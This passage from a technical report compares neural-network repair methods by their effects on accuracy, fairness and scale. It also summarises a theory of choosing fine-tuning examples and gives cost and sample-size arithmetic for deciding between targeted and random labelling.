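Some repairs made the model treat groups of people less equally. On a dataset of faces, 3M-DNN, a single-layer method, raised a measure of unequal treatment by race from 0.020 to 0.029. INNER, which adjusts neurons so that images the model gets wrong produce more normal internal features, lowered it from 0.020 to 0.013. No method did best on all of accuracy, errors corrected, new errors, robustness and fairness.

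Larger models were harder to repair. Apricot corrected more than 70% of the errors made by an eight-layer digit classifier, but only 2.6% of those made by a 69-layer classifier of small photographs. It lowered the accuracy of a 249-layer ImageNet model by more than 10%. HybridRepair, which copies labels to neighbouring cases, also lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

You et al. could reduce some of the side effects by combining the old and new models' predictions, for instance by averaging their confidence in each answer. Combining predictions requires running both models on every input.

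The study ranks complete methods, so it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the update method. Some methods used only the original training data, while others used additional examples from the repair set. None of the 16 was plain fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples from the repair set. A developer would need that control to decide whether targeting was worthwhile.

### A theory of choosing examples for fine-tuning

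In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) derive mathematically when chosen examples should work better than random ones. Their model is a single attention layer, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. They first fit a large set of weights to plentiful pretraining data, then freeze those weights and fine-tune by learning a rank-one addition from far fewer labelled examples.

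Whatever pretraining got wrong acts like noise in the fine-tuning data. In the simplest version of the model, the strength of this noise is

Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q.

Δ is the noise in the data, Q₀ and Q measure the sizes of the true and learned weights, and M measures how well the two align. If pretraining is perfect, M and Q both equal Q₀, and only Δ/2 remains.

The developer has a large pool of unlabelled examples and can label only some of them. The rule is to run the frozen layer on the whole pool and label the examples whose attention scores are closest to the average. The frozen layer then behaves almost identically on every chosen example, so its errors vary less and are harder to confuse with the new pattern. The noise falls to

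Δ/2 + Q₀ − M²/Q,

a reduction of (Q − M)²/Q. With Δ = 0, M = 1 and Q₀ = Q = 2, it falls from 2 to 1.5. If Q equals M, choosing examples in this way doesn't reduce the noise at all.

Duranthon and colleagues also consider multiplying the frozen layer's attention scores by a single number. The best choice is M/Q, or 0.5 in this example, which reduces the noise to exactly the same value. So in this simple version, a developer could get the same reduction by tuning one number and labelling random examples.

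In simulations with the standard form of attention, the chosen examples gave a lower test error than random ones at every noise level tried. The advantage was largest when the noise was strong and the developer could label only a small share of the pool.

The theory assumes artificial data from a source with the same structure as the model. Duranthon and colleagues caution that their rule doesn't explore the full range of inputs, because it picks examples on which the frozen layer behaves almost identically. The rule would need to be extended to handle data that fall into several distinct groups. On the moderation platform, it might select only typical messages for labeling and never include any in the dialect. The rule helps a model learn a new task from few labels, but it doesn't target the model's failures.

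### When ordinary fine-tuning is enough

The comparison depends largely on how common the failing cases are in ordinary data. On the moderation platform, where 2% of messages are in the dialect, random labelling costs about $53 for each dialect message it finds. Targeted labelling costs $4 per message plus $2,000 for the search, so it is cheaper if the platform needs more than about 40 dialect examples. If 30% of messages were in the dialect, random labelling would cost about $6.30 per dialect example, and targeted labelling would be cheaper only beyond about 860 examples. The random labels would also cover the rest of the traffic.

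Ordinary data from a subject may also be enough when the model is weak across that whole subject. The curated mathematics text and the new medical questions both worked about as well as data chosen based on the model's particular failures. A developer can then skip the detailed search for failures and buy or generate correct examples from the subject.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor choice when the model already does well on the available data. The loss is then low on most examples, as it was on Epifano's chat data, and the rare failures contribute little to the update. Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to work less well when similar cases need different answers. In the vision-language study, training on randomly drawn correct pairs nearly matched targeted training on overall accuracy but corrected fewer of the held-out failures. If the model has already finished training, a large amount of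 any extra text may do more harm than good, as it did for Qwen3-4B.

A developer who can't tell in advance which kind of data will work better can spend a small part of the budget on each and compare the results on the held-out failures and on retained behaviour. The number of held-out failures limits how small a difference the trial can detect. If one version corrects 30% of them and the other 20%, the developer needs roughly 300 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two results as independent. The platform has about 120, enough to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points. Because both versions are tested on the same failures, comparing the results failure by failure can make the comparison more precise.
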